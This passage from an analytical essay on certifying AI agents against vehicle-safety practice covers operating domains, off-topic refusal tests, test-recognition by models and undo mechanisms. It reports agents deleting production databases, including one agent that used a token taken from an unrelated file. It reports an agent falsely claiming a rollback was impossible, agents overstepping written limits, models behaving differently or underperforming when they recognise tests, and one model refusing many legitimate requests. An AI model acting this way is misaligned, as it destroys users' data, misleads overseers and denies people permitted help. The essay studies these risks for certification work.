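Tuan and Sanyal also describe a case in which they ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank, alongside the normal process, to screen new customers. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Screening names was the agent's assigned task, so a list of permitted actions and subjects would have allowed it to handle both cases. The bank could have excluded them only if someone had thought of accents as a condition of use.

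Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a proposal closer to the driving domain in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*. They certify only a subset of the world states that an agent could reach. Five kinds of condition define the subset: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. At run time, software estimates the current state and classifies it as inside or outside the subset. If it is outside, the software restricts the plan or a human takes over.

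In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on the residents of three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim, but the robot may use it at a limited speed, much as a car slows down in the rain.

However, the answer can only be as accurate as the estimate it relies on. A robot can measure the light in a corridor, but an email agent would have to judge whether a manager's "fine by me" authorised a payment or just acknowledged a message. Bensalem and colleagues' paper is a position paper with a worked example, so nobody knows yet how often such estimates would be wrong.

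Rules about the order of actions look easier to enforce. For example, an airline agent might have to confirm a customer's identity before it changes a booking. Bensalem and colleagues cite a system called Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and checks them while the agent works. It achieved perfect compliance on airline and retail benchmarks.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each backup safety device its own "micro-ODD", a narrow set of circumstances that suits it, instead of using one domain for the whole system. In slow traffic, a car might rely on radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras to look further ahead and slow down in good time. A simple detector recognises the circumstances and selects the device. Engineers can build these devices in the conventional way and check them thoroughly, even if they can't do the same for the AI that drives the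 car.

This idea suits agents fairly well. The airline could put a guard in front of the refund tool that checks three things in its database: the booking belongs to the logged-in customer, the fare is refundable, and the amount is no more than she paid. These checks don't depend on the conversation, so the agent couldn't refund too much even if it completely misunderstood her. It could still refund the wrong one of her two bookings, because the database doesn't show which one she meant.

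### Roads are open-ended too

The discussion so far may overstate how well a car's operating conditions can be defined. ISO accepts that in practice no description of a driving domain will cover everything a vehicle may meet. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call defining such conditions "extremely challenging" for complex systems. The range of a single condition, such as speed or altitude, can be quite obvious, but they consider some links between conditions, for example those involving weather, almost impossible to define in advance. Even rain is hard to specify, and BSI asks developers to state the period and area over which they measure it, because a vehicle may drive through a burst far heavier than the average.

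Ryan and McDermid raise the deeper problem that people define a domain in human terms, such as fog or road markings, while a learned component works on arrays of numbers and may fail in conditions that no person would think to list. They show a picture of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle after its software had repeatedly reclassified what it was detecting. Murals and people with bicycles are both common sights on city streets. Ryan and McDermid warn that a detailed written domain can create false confidence, and they propose investigating where the learned component actually works, though they aren't sure how feasible that is.

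If they are right, the robotaxi's certificate depends on a weaker assumption than it appears to, and the agent has partly the same problem. The difference between the robotaxi and the agent is still large, for two reasons.

One is that physical conditions come with a measure of distance. Christensen and colleagues use this to build a domain from data instead of from an expert's list. They take recorded conditions that belong to the domain, each described by a set of numbers. Every recorded point i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as x gets further away. They combine the scores of all N points as follows:

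α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The new condition is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. If its scores from two recorded points are 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest are too far away to matter, α(x) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The method relies on nearby numbers describing similar conditions, but requests in ordinary language can be worded almost identically and require different responses. An airline may have to grant "refund my ticket" and refuse "refund my wife's ticket". Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found an adequate measure of distance for the meanings that language models handle. Without one, an agent can't detect that it is gradually nearing its limit, as a car can when rain gets heavier.

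The other reason is that a strange object on the road doesn't change the car's function. With a sofa in the lane, the car still has to steer, brake or stop. An unusual request can give an agent a different function, with hazards that nobody has analysed. So the objection holds best for a single-function agent, whose surroundings may be about as open-ended as a car's. It is much weaker for the office assistant, whose function changes with each request.

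### The airline agent's domain

The airline agent is in between, since it has only three tools but takes requests in free text. Its domain might read as follows:

1. The customer has logged in and writes in English.
2. The booking is in the customer's own name, for a flight that this airline operates.
3. The customer wants to see the booking, change its date or time, or get a refund.
4. The flight leaves in more than 24 hours.
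5. The agent can use only the tools that read, change and refund bookings.
6. A refund goes to the original card, and is at most $500 and no more than the customer paid.
7. The booking and payment systems are working, and the airline has not declared a major disruption.
8. If any condition fails or is in doubt, the agent changes nothing and passes the conversation to staff.

Ordinary code can check most of this from the login, the booking record and the status of the airline's systems. Line 3 is the exception because the model has to interpret what the customer wants, and line 8 depends partly on that interpretation.

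An ordinary request can fall outside the domain. Suppose a man asks to move his mother's flight to Friday, and explains that he booked and paid for it. The request is outside the domain because the booking is in his mother's name, and code will detect that. But an airline must get requests like this every day. If it wants the agent to help with them, it has to rewrite line 2 to define who may act for whom, which is hard because family arrangements vary.

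The airline has cancelled another customer's flight, which was due to leave next week. She asks for a refund, and asks whether the airline will also pay for the hotel she can no longer use. Only the refund is inside the agent's domain. The agent has no tool for paying hotel bills, but no check on its tools will stop it from writing "yes, we'll cover that".

The hardest of the three looks the most routine. A customer asks to move to Thursday's flight, provided he can still catch the last ferry to the island where he is staying. The booking is his, date changes are allowed, and the request meets every condition that code can check. But the agent has no ferry timetable, so it should say so or pass him to staff. If it guesses and changes the flight, the records will show a normal transaction.

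As with a robotaxi, a certifier would therefore have to test how well the agent recognises when a request is outside its domain, as well as how well it handles requests within it. By the rule of three, the certifier would need to test 3,000 independent out-of-domain requests and find no mistakes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent mishandles at most one in 1,000 of them.

The airline can probably find them because it has years of customer messages, which show what people ask for and how often. A tester can use these to draw a realistic sample from both sides of the line. The company that sells the office assistant has no such archive for the new tasks that future customers will come up with.

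## Does a narrow permit hold when the capability is general?

A written domain sets out which requests the airline agent should handle, but the agent's model can do much more than the job requires. This extra ability is surplus capability. A train controller has almost none, which makes it much easier to certify.

### One function, or whatever training produced

Engineers who write the software for a driverless metro train start from requirements, such as "apply the emergency brake if the train exceeds the speed limit", and write and test code for each one. Every piece of code should serve a requirement, so an assessor can also trace the code back to the requirements. In aviation, developers following DO-178C look for code that the requirements-based tests never run, then explain or remove it. Surplus ability in such a system would show up as code that nobody can explain.

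The train's controller can also only accelerate, brake and open the doors, so an assessor can list how each action might go wrong. The brakes, for example, might come on too late, too weakly, at the wrong moment or not at all. The list may miss something, but it is finite, and every failure on it involves one of those three actions.

Developers of a general model, by contrast, train it to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody writes a requirement for translating contracts, so an assessor who finds that ability has no requirement to trace it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite one definition of agents that includes pursuing goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance". This makes agents useful, but the assessor has to test the model to find out what it can do.

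The airline then narrows the model's role, and the easiest way is to write instructions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, each with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour. They then asked each agent 3,351 exam questions unrelated to its job, along with some requests it should have accepted.

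| Model | Off-topic questions refused | Proper requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 25.5% | 99.5% |

The 12 models in the main English comparison failed to refuse about 30 per cent of the off-topic questions. The paper gives an average of 12 per cent, which matches three of the larger models. Mistral refused almost all the off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the requests it was supposed to help with. These are open models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Reminding the model of its role in the prompt helped a good deal.

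Answering an off-topic exam question harms nobody, but other off-topic answers might do harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains the settings of a clinical research platform. A user might ask it for a diagnosis, and even a correct answer could break the rules.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

Completing a task in a test shows that an agent has the ability, but failing shows only that it failed with those particular prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. Researchers call the search for conditions that bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that thorough elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes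 that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so it is unclear how much effort is enough.

The same model's score can vary widely with its scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 per cent of the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a later model on a related test, SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

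Those comparisons change several things at once. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried to isolate the scaffold's effect by testing five models with three scaffolds on the same general-assistant questions. One scaffold let the model alternate between planning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold.

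That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Still, the results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions. A certifier therefore can't assume that this dependence will lessen as models improve.

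A different scaffold can also lower a score. *AgentCompass* (2026) ran models in a common set-up, where GLM-5.2 scored 15 points above its official result on one benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on another.

Letting the same model use more computation on a task can have a similar effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models use many more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

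| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

So testing with a fixed budget misses a lot of ability on some tasks and almost none on others. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The scoring is also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and, on most of the benchmarks, needed only one to be correct. A customer wouldn't know which of 999 answers to use, but generous scoring is appropriate for an assessor who wants to know what a determined user could do with the model.

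The effect is larger in the institute's cybersecurity tests, which measure tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the task length the best models could manage from about two hours to 14.

This is partly reassuring for the airline, which controls most of the ways extra ability could emerge. It chooses the scaffold and the tools, and it can cap the tokens each conversation uses. But it doesn't control the prompts, because every passenger writes a new one.

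### Tests that a model recognises

A test is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Physical machines have failed this condition, but only because someone designed them to. In 2015 US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. A language model may detect a test without anyone having programmed it to do so.

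*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and agent sessions. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its predecessors.

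Models that can tell a test from real use when asked do not necessarily act on the difference. It is less clear how often they do, though Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. According to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the International AI Safety Report also concludes that some models can alter their behaviour when they recognise a test.

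Evaluators already doubt their own results when a model remarks that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to give full results for one set of tests because the model so often made such remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another model for the same reason.

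A certifier can't correct for this with a safety margin, because the error could be in either direction. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or break them because nothing in a simulation has consequences. It might also deliberately underperform. The airline could reduce the clues that reveal a test by replaying real customers' messages through the real scaffold and simulating only the payments.

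### Capability and permission as separate grades

If nobody can say exactly what a model can do, a certifier might instead grade what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this for companies, based on their work at ExxonMobil. They grade each system from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for the autonomy the company allows.

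| Grade | Capability (C) | Human's part at the allowed level (A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Starts every task and corrects mistakes directly |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Asks for advice and takes all the actions |
| 3 | Completes tasks that a human defines, using tools | Supervises, and can approve or reverse actions |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Sets goals and limits, but doesn't approve each step |
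| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts | Sets policy in advance |

Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which limits the level it can receive, so a C4 system can go no higher than A4. They then consider how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable, they choose a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

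One example from Zheng and colleagues is a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialised agents. Each is only C3, but together they can find a gap, work out its cause and start a job to fill it, so Zheng and colleagues grade the whole system C4. The company runs it at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person monitors the results and approves the actions that matter most. In a second example, a C3 system that helps engineers run oil wells may only give advice, because a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down the well.

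The separation is useful, and it fits the earlier airline example, where the agent's level changed when the airline removed a staff member's approval without changing the model. But Zheng and colleagues treat the capability grade as an upper bound on what a system could do, and the evidence on elicitation shows that a test provides a lower bound. Their grade can therefore underrate a system. Underrating makes the ceiling stricter, which is harmless, but it weakens the risk assessment, because reviewers who think a system can only give advice may not lock a tool that they assume it can't use.

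The C grades also measure how well a system plans, not how many kinds of work it can do. A system that only repairs sensor data and one that could also write malicious software can both be graded C4. Surplus capability would need to be graded separately, for example on the generality scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use.

### What holds an agent to the lower level

An A3 grade does not by itself keep a system operating at that level. As technical safeguards, the sensor-data system acts with the rights of the person who made the request, stops after a set number of loops and keeps a log that nobody can alter. But if the user is allowed to start a repair job, so is the system, and the log records mistakes without preventing them. Unless the software itself holds the job until someone approves it, keeping the system at A3 still depends on the agent asking for approval first.

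*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes several ways to limit an agent, only some of which depend on the model's behaviour.

| Control | In the airline's case | Does it depend on the model complying? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | The prompt forbids refunds above $500 | Yes |
| Escalation | The agent calls staff when it is unsure | Yes, if the agent judges its own doubt |
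| Checkpoint | The software pauses before every refund | No |
| Tool provisioning | The agent has no tool for paying hotel bills | No |
| Tool fencing | The refund tool rejects any amount above $500 | No |
| Write staging | A refund stays a draft until someone releases it | No |

Instructions are the weakest of these, and Safin and Balta don't count them among their tactics. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found that agents overstepped written limits in 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model, when there was no other way to reach the goal. The rates are therefore an upper bound for ordinary work.

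The evidence a certifier needs depends on whether the $500 limit is an instruction to the model or is built into the refund tool. If it is an instruction, the certifier has to estimate how often the model breaks it across everything passengers might write, allowing for untested prompts and for the model recognising when it is being tested. Even Qwen-3's 99.3 per cent refusal rate would let through about 70 off-topic requests in every 10,000. If the limit is in the refund tool, an engineer can read the code and test it with $499, $500 and $501. For limits of this kind, the certifier can assume the model might output anything, so the result holds even if the model is more capable than its tests showed.

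The best reply to the worry about surplus capability is that an agent can use only what its deployment lets it reach. The airline agent may be able to write a program, but it has nowhere to run one. Safin and Balta point out that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and permission to change it in another, so a certifier can assess each deployment by the access it gives the model. They support the approach with two worked examples rather than measured failure rates, but it relies on ordinary access control, which engineers understand well.

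Access limits still leave the two gaps described earlier. One is what the agent writes to customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, and no limit on tools would have prevented that. The other is the office assistant's terminal, which lets the assistant use abilities its job doesn't require. The developer can confine the terminal to an isolated machine, but each useful connection to the worker's files and accounts partly undoes that isolation.

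### The comparison with a professional licence

Human professionals also have abilities that their licenses don't cover. A pilot may be able to write software or forge a signature, and the flight examiner checks neither. Zheng and colleagues draw the same parallel with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval. So general ability can't by itself rule out a narrow permit.

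But a licence depends on more than the examination. Examiners know from long experience how human skills go together, so they can assume that a candidate who flies well also has a good deal of common sense. Agents' skills are more uneven, and the agents in Princeton's reliability tests were often poor at telling which of their own tasks would fail. A pilot who abuses a licence can also lose a career, but an agent has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the company that runs it. That company can't simply trust the agent to be careful.

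Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this patchiness in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider agents that pursue multi-step goals and choose each action based on the current situation and the goal. Suppose a certifier wants a guarantee that such an agent will succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal. They prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, an agent that isn't optimal will break this guarantee on some sufficiently long goal. Even with δ at 0.9, there is a goal on which that agent succeeds less than a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

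They therefore propose certifying an agent's grasp of one step at a time, such as submitting an order form. The tester gives the agent a series of choices between goals that involve repeating the step. The point at which its choice switches reveals P̂, the probability of success that its behaviour implies. If the agent is within δ of optimal on these goals, with δ now below 0.5, and each goal has at most n stages, then P̂ is close to the true probability P:

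|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 49, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.8, the error is at most about 0.02.

This supports licensing an agent for particular work, but the method is far from ready to certify an agent for the airline. The tester has to know the true probability beforehand, and the proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely. The method also certifies only what the agent expects to happen, not whether it should act, so an agent could correctly predict that a refund will go through and still pay the wrong person.

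### Robots that run on general models

Physical systems used to be single-function machines, while general-purpose agents were digital, but that is changing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, which adapts its general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model to control robots. Gemini Robotics follows instructions in everyday language, and in demonstrations it folded paper and packed a snack into a bag. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect the new agents to include robots.

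As with the office assistant, an assessor can't list the functions of such a robot, because its hand is a general-purpose tool, much like a terminal. A separate controller can limit the robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what the model outputs, just as a fenced refund tool limits a payment. But a robot that stays within those limits could still hand a patient the wrong pills.

A robotaxi still has one function, and an airline agent with three tightly restricted tools has only a few ways to act on the world apart from what it writes. For a certifier, the important distinction is whether engineers can list a system's possible actions, and there are now robots and software agents of both kinds.

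## Do digital actions leave less time to intervene or undo?

A certifier who has a full list of a system's actions still needs to know what happens after a wrong one. A robotaxi can often brake in time, but an agent's command can take effect in a fraction of a second.

But speed is only one of three quantities that matter. The others are how soon someone notices the mistake and whether anyone can still undo it. A person can undo a mistake only if

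D + R < W

Here D is the time until someone notices, R is the time that person needs to respond, and W is the window after the action in which an undo still works. A fast action with a long window may be safer than a slow one that can't be undone.

| Action | Time to take effect | When someone notices | Undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking a car from 50 km/h | About 2 seconds | At once | The car can drive on |
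| Halting a train from 160 km/h | About 45 seconds, over 1 km | At once | The train can start again |
| Deleting a database | Seconds | When someone needs the data | Possible if a separate copy exists |
| Sending an email | Seconds | Often when the recipient replies | Possible only before it leaves |
| Making a payment | Seconds to days | When someone checks the account | Simple before it settles, hard afterwards |

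The braking figures assume that the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, and the train by 1.

Stopping a vehicle usually removes the danger. An agent is even easier to stop, because the scaffold only has to end the loop, but stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done and may leave a job half finished. If the office assistant stops after cancelling one hotel and before booking another, the worker has no room booked.

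### Three fast losses

Long before AI agents existed, software was losing money faster than people could react. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a fault in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the old code there no longer stopped trading once it had filled an order. In 45 minutes, that code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 per second.

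Knight's systems began emailing staff about the error at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. They sent 97 emails, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusual volume of shares building up and couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the same fault there. Knight couldn't undo the trades by restoring its own records, because every trade had another firm on the other side.

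In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds and hosts software, when the agent deleted a database. Fortune (2025) reports that it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent wrote afterwards that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", though its account of the incident was unreliable. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work, but the database was recovered.

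The rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin could have undone the changes all along, but at first he believed the agent's claim that he couldn't. A certifier therefore shouldn't count an undo as available if the operator has to learn about it from the agent that made the mistake.

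In April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its login details didn't match. It took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume also held the backups that PocketOS relied on.

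Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS used a copy that was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway had separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine-second deletion, but most of the outage was spent reaching someone who could restore the data, and a provider can shorten that delay.

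### One reviewer for one agent

A person checking an agent's actions as a safeguard may not be able to keep up. If the agent acts every 2 seconds and the reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, she can check only one action in 15.

If she checks them in order, after an hour she has only reached what the agent did in the fourth minute, so she is 56 minutes behind. If she picks actions at random, she stays up to date but has a 1 in 15 chance of seeing any particular mistake. The agent would have to make about ten mistakes before she had an even chance of seeing one of them:

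1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

The company could instead make the agent wait for approval, but each action would then take 32 seconds rather than 2, which removes most of the benefit of a fast agent. Requiring approval only for riskier actions would reduce the delay. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied a set of approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs of agents on ordinary benchmark tasks. The rules mostly let an agent read data freely but pause it before changes it can't easily undo. They would have paused 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or about 22 per cent.

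At that rate, the average action would take about 8.5 seconds, and one agent would take up three-quarters of the reviewer's time, so she couldn't also review a second copy working at the same pace. The recordings all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they can't show whether a reviewer would have made the right decisions.

Counting actions may also understate how much an agent does. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 per second. Nobody can review individual deletions at that speed, so the check has to come before the command runs.

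### Why software can be easier to repair

The worst physical harm is permanent, even though these cases make agents look worse than vehicles. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, and a driver may have only a second or two to prevent one. A company that stores data can give itself days to catch or undo a mistake by keeping old versions, delaying deletions, or holding changes until someone has reviewed them. Both of the deleted databases were recovered.

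At Railway, how long a user had to reverse a deletion depended on the interface used. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee told another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion through the API was permanent.

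Railway then gave the API the same 48 hours to undo a deletion (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). That made the same mistake reversible without any change to the model, its instructions or its autonomy level. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the action and its environment, not on the agent. Zheng and colleagues reach a similar view from industrial work. They contrast a coding agent's change to a program in version control, which can be undone, with a command to a chemical process, which cannot.

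Speed alone doesn't make digital actions impossible to certify, because a certifier could require many of them to have a longer undo window than any vehicle can offer. But someone has to build the undo mechanism before the mistake happens. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent wiped a finished season from a production server, leaving the show unable to air. Even a full restore can't repair all the harm done in the meantime, such as the disruption to PocketOS customers that Saturday.

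### How undo works and where it fails

The simplest way to undo an agent's actions is to save the whole state and restore it later. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include the code, the agent's memory and the contents of the database, all of which a user can restore with one click. Neon, which supplies the database technology, stores changes alongside the old data instead of overwriting it. It typically keeps this history for up to seven days, so a mistake noticed after eight days may be impossible to undo.

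Another method is to undo the steps one by one. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the job fails, while STRATUS keeps a stack of what its agents have done and works back through it. Suppose the airline agent changes a flight, charges the difference and emails a confirmation. To undo this, it would send a correction, refund the charge and restore the old flight. But the passenger has already read the first email and may have booked a hotel because of it.

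Rolling back the agent itself is easy. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

Staging delays an action so that a mistake can be cancelled before it needs undoing. On Railway's website, changes to a project collect in a list that a person can inspect, and they take effect only when that person deploys them. Similarly, if the airline holds each refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel a wrong one without involving a bank. Once the money has settled in someone else's account, the airline needs that person, the bank or a court to get it back. The hold makes every honest passenger wait a day, and it helps only if a person or an automated system checks the refunds during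 that time.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that papers describe many rollback mechanisms but almost never report how often recovery succeeds, how much data it loses or what it costs. It also warns that a restore can look correct even when an effect outside the system has happened twice. For example, an agent that returns to a checkpoint from before a payment may pay again.

Waghmare and Sufi ran some small-scale tests of undoing an agent's actions. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also destroyed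 a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The researchers chose these cases to test specific claims about undo, so the results don't show how often recovery fails.

They set three conditions for an exact undo: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS didn't meet the second condition, because only Railway could reach the disaster backups. Knight didn't meet the third. Nor does any leak of personal data, because the reader still knows the information after the message is deleted.

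The file and database tests show that a task's reversibility depends both on its tools, which fix the kinds of undo that exist, and on what other people do afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026), by contrast, treats reversibility as something that the tools determine and that a developer can know before work starts. A certifier could approve a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but would also have to ask what happens to work that people add during that time.

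### One level for many actions

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The airline agent could meet all five in one afternoon.

| Class | What an undo takes | Airline example | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a booking | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the saved state | Editing an internal note | Act, then notify |
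| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Changing a flight while the old one still has seats | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person or an outside process | Refunding the wrong booking | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No undo exists | Sending a passenger's details to a stranger | Never act alone |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. If the two people who wrote the scale can't yet apply it consistently, a certifier would need to run recovery tests on the tools in question.

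Reversibility also can't determine whether an action needs approval unless severity is considered too, as Waghmare and Sufi accept. Their rules put any message meant for an outsider in R4, because nobody can unread it. Taken literally, the rules would prevent the airline agent from telling a passenger her departure time without approval. That message is irreversible, but there is nothing to undo if it is correct, and a second message will usually fix it if it is slightly wrong.

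A single level for the whole agent cannot reflect these differences. If the airline sets the level by the worst action, staff must approve every lookup, but if it sets the level by the typical action, the agent can make serious mistakes without approval. Rabanser and colleagues had the same problem when they scored agents. They kept safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. The A3 grade that Zheng and colleagues use also has this problem, because it requires that a human approve an action, that someone can reverse it, or that safeguards limit the harm, and one agent's actions may meet different parts of that test.

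*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) sets a separate level for each kind of action. In one example, an agent removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. It can safely read every message, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a genuine email, so reading and deleting can have different levels. This guide for security managers includes no trial results, but its approach fits the evidence better than giving each agent a single level.

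Grading an agent separately for each kind of action also has a precedent in driving, where SAE's levels apply to a feature and not to the whole car. The same car may have a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking system. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the airline agent could be graded A.4 for reading bookings and for date changes that it can reverse, and A.3 for refunds. Each grade would hold only for the tool and the undo window that the certifier had tested.

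## What changes when thousands of copies run at once?

An agent will rarely run as a single copy, even if it has a separate grade for each tool. Thousands of passengers may write to the airline at once, and the scaffold starts a new copy of the agent for each conversation. More copies handle more tasks, so they produce more failures even if the copies fail independently. They also share every defect in the model and the scaffold, and if they can read each other's work, a mistake may spread from one copy to another.

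### More tasks, more failures

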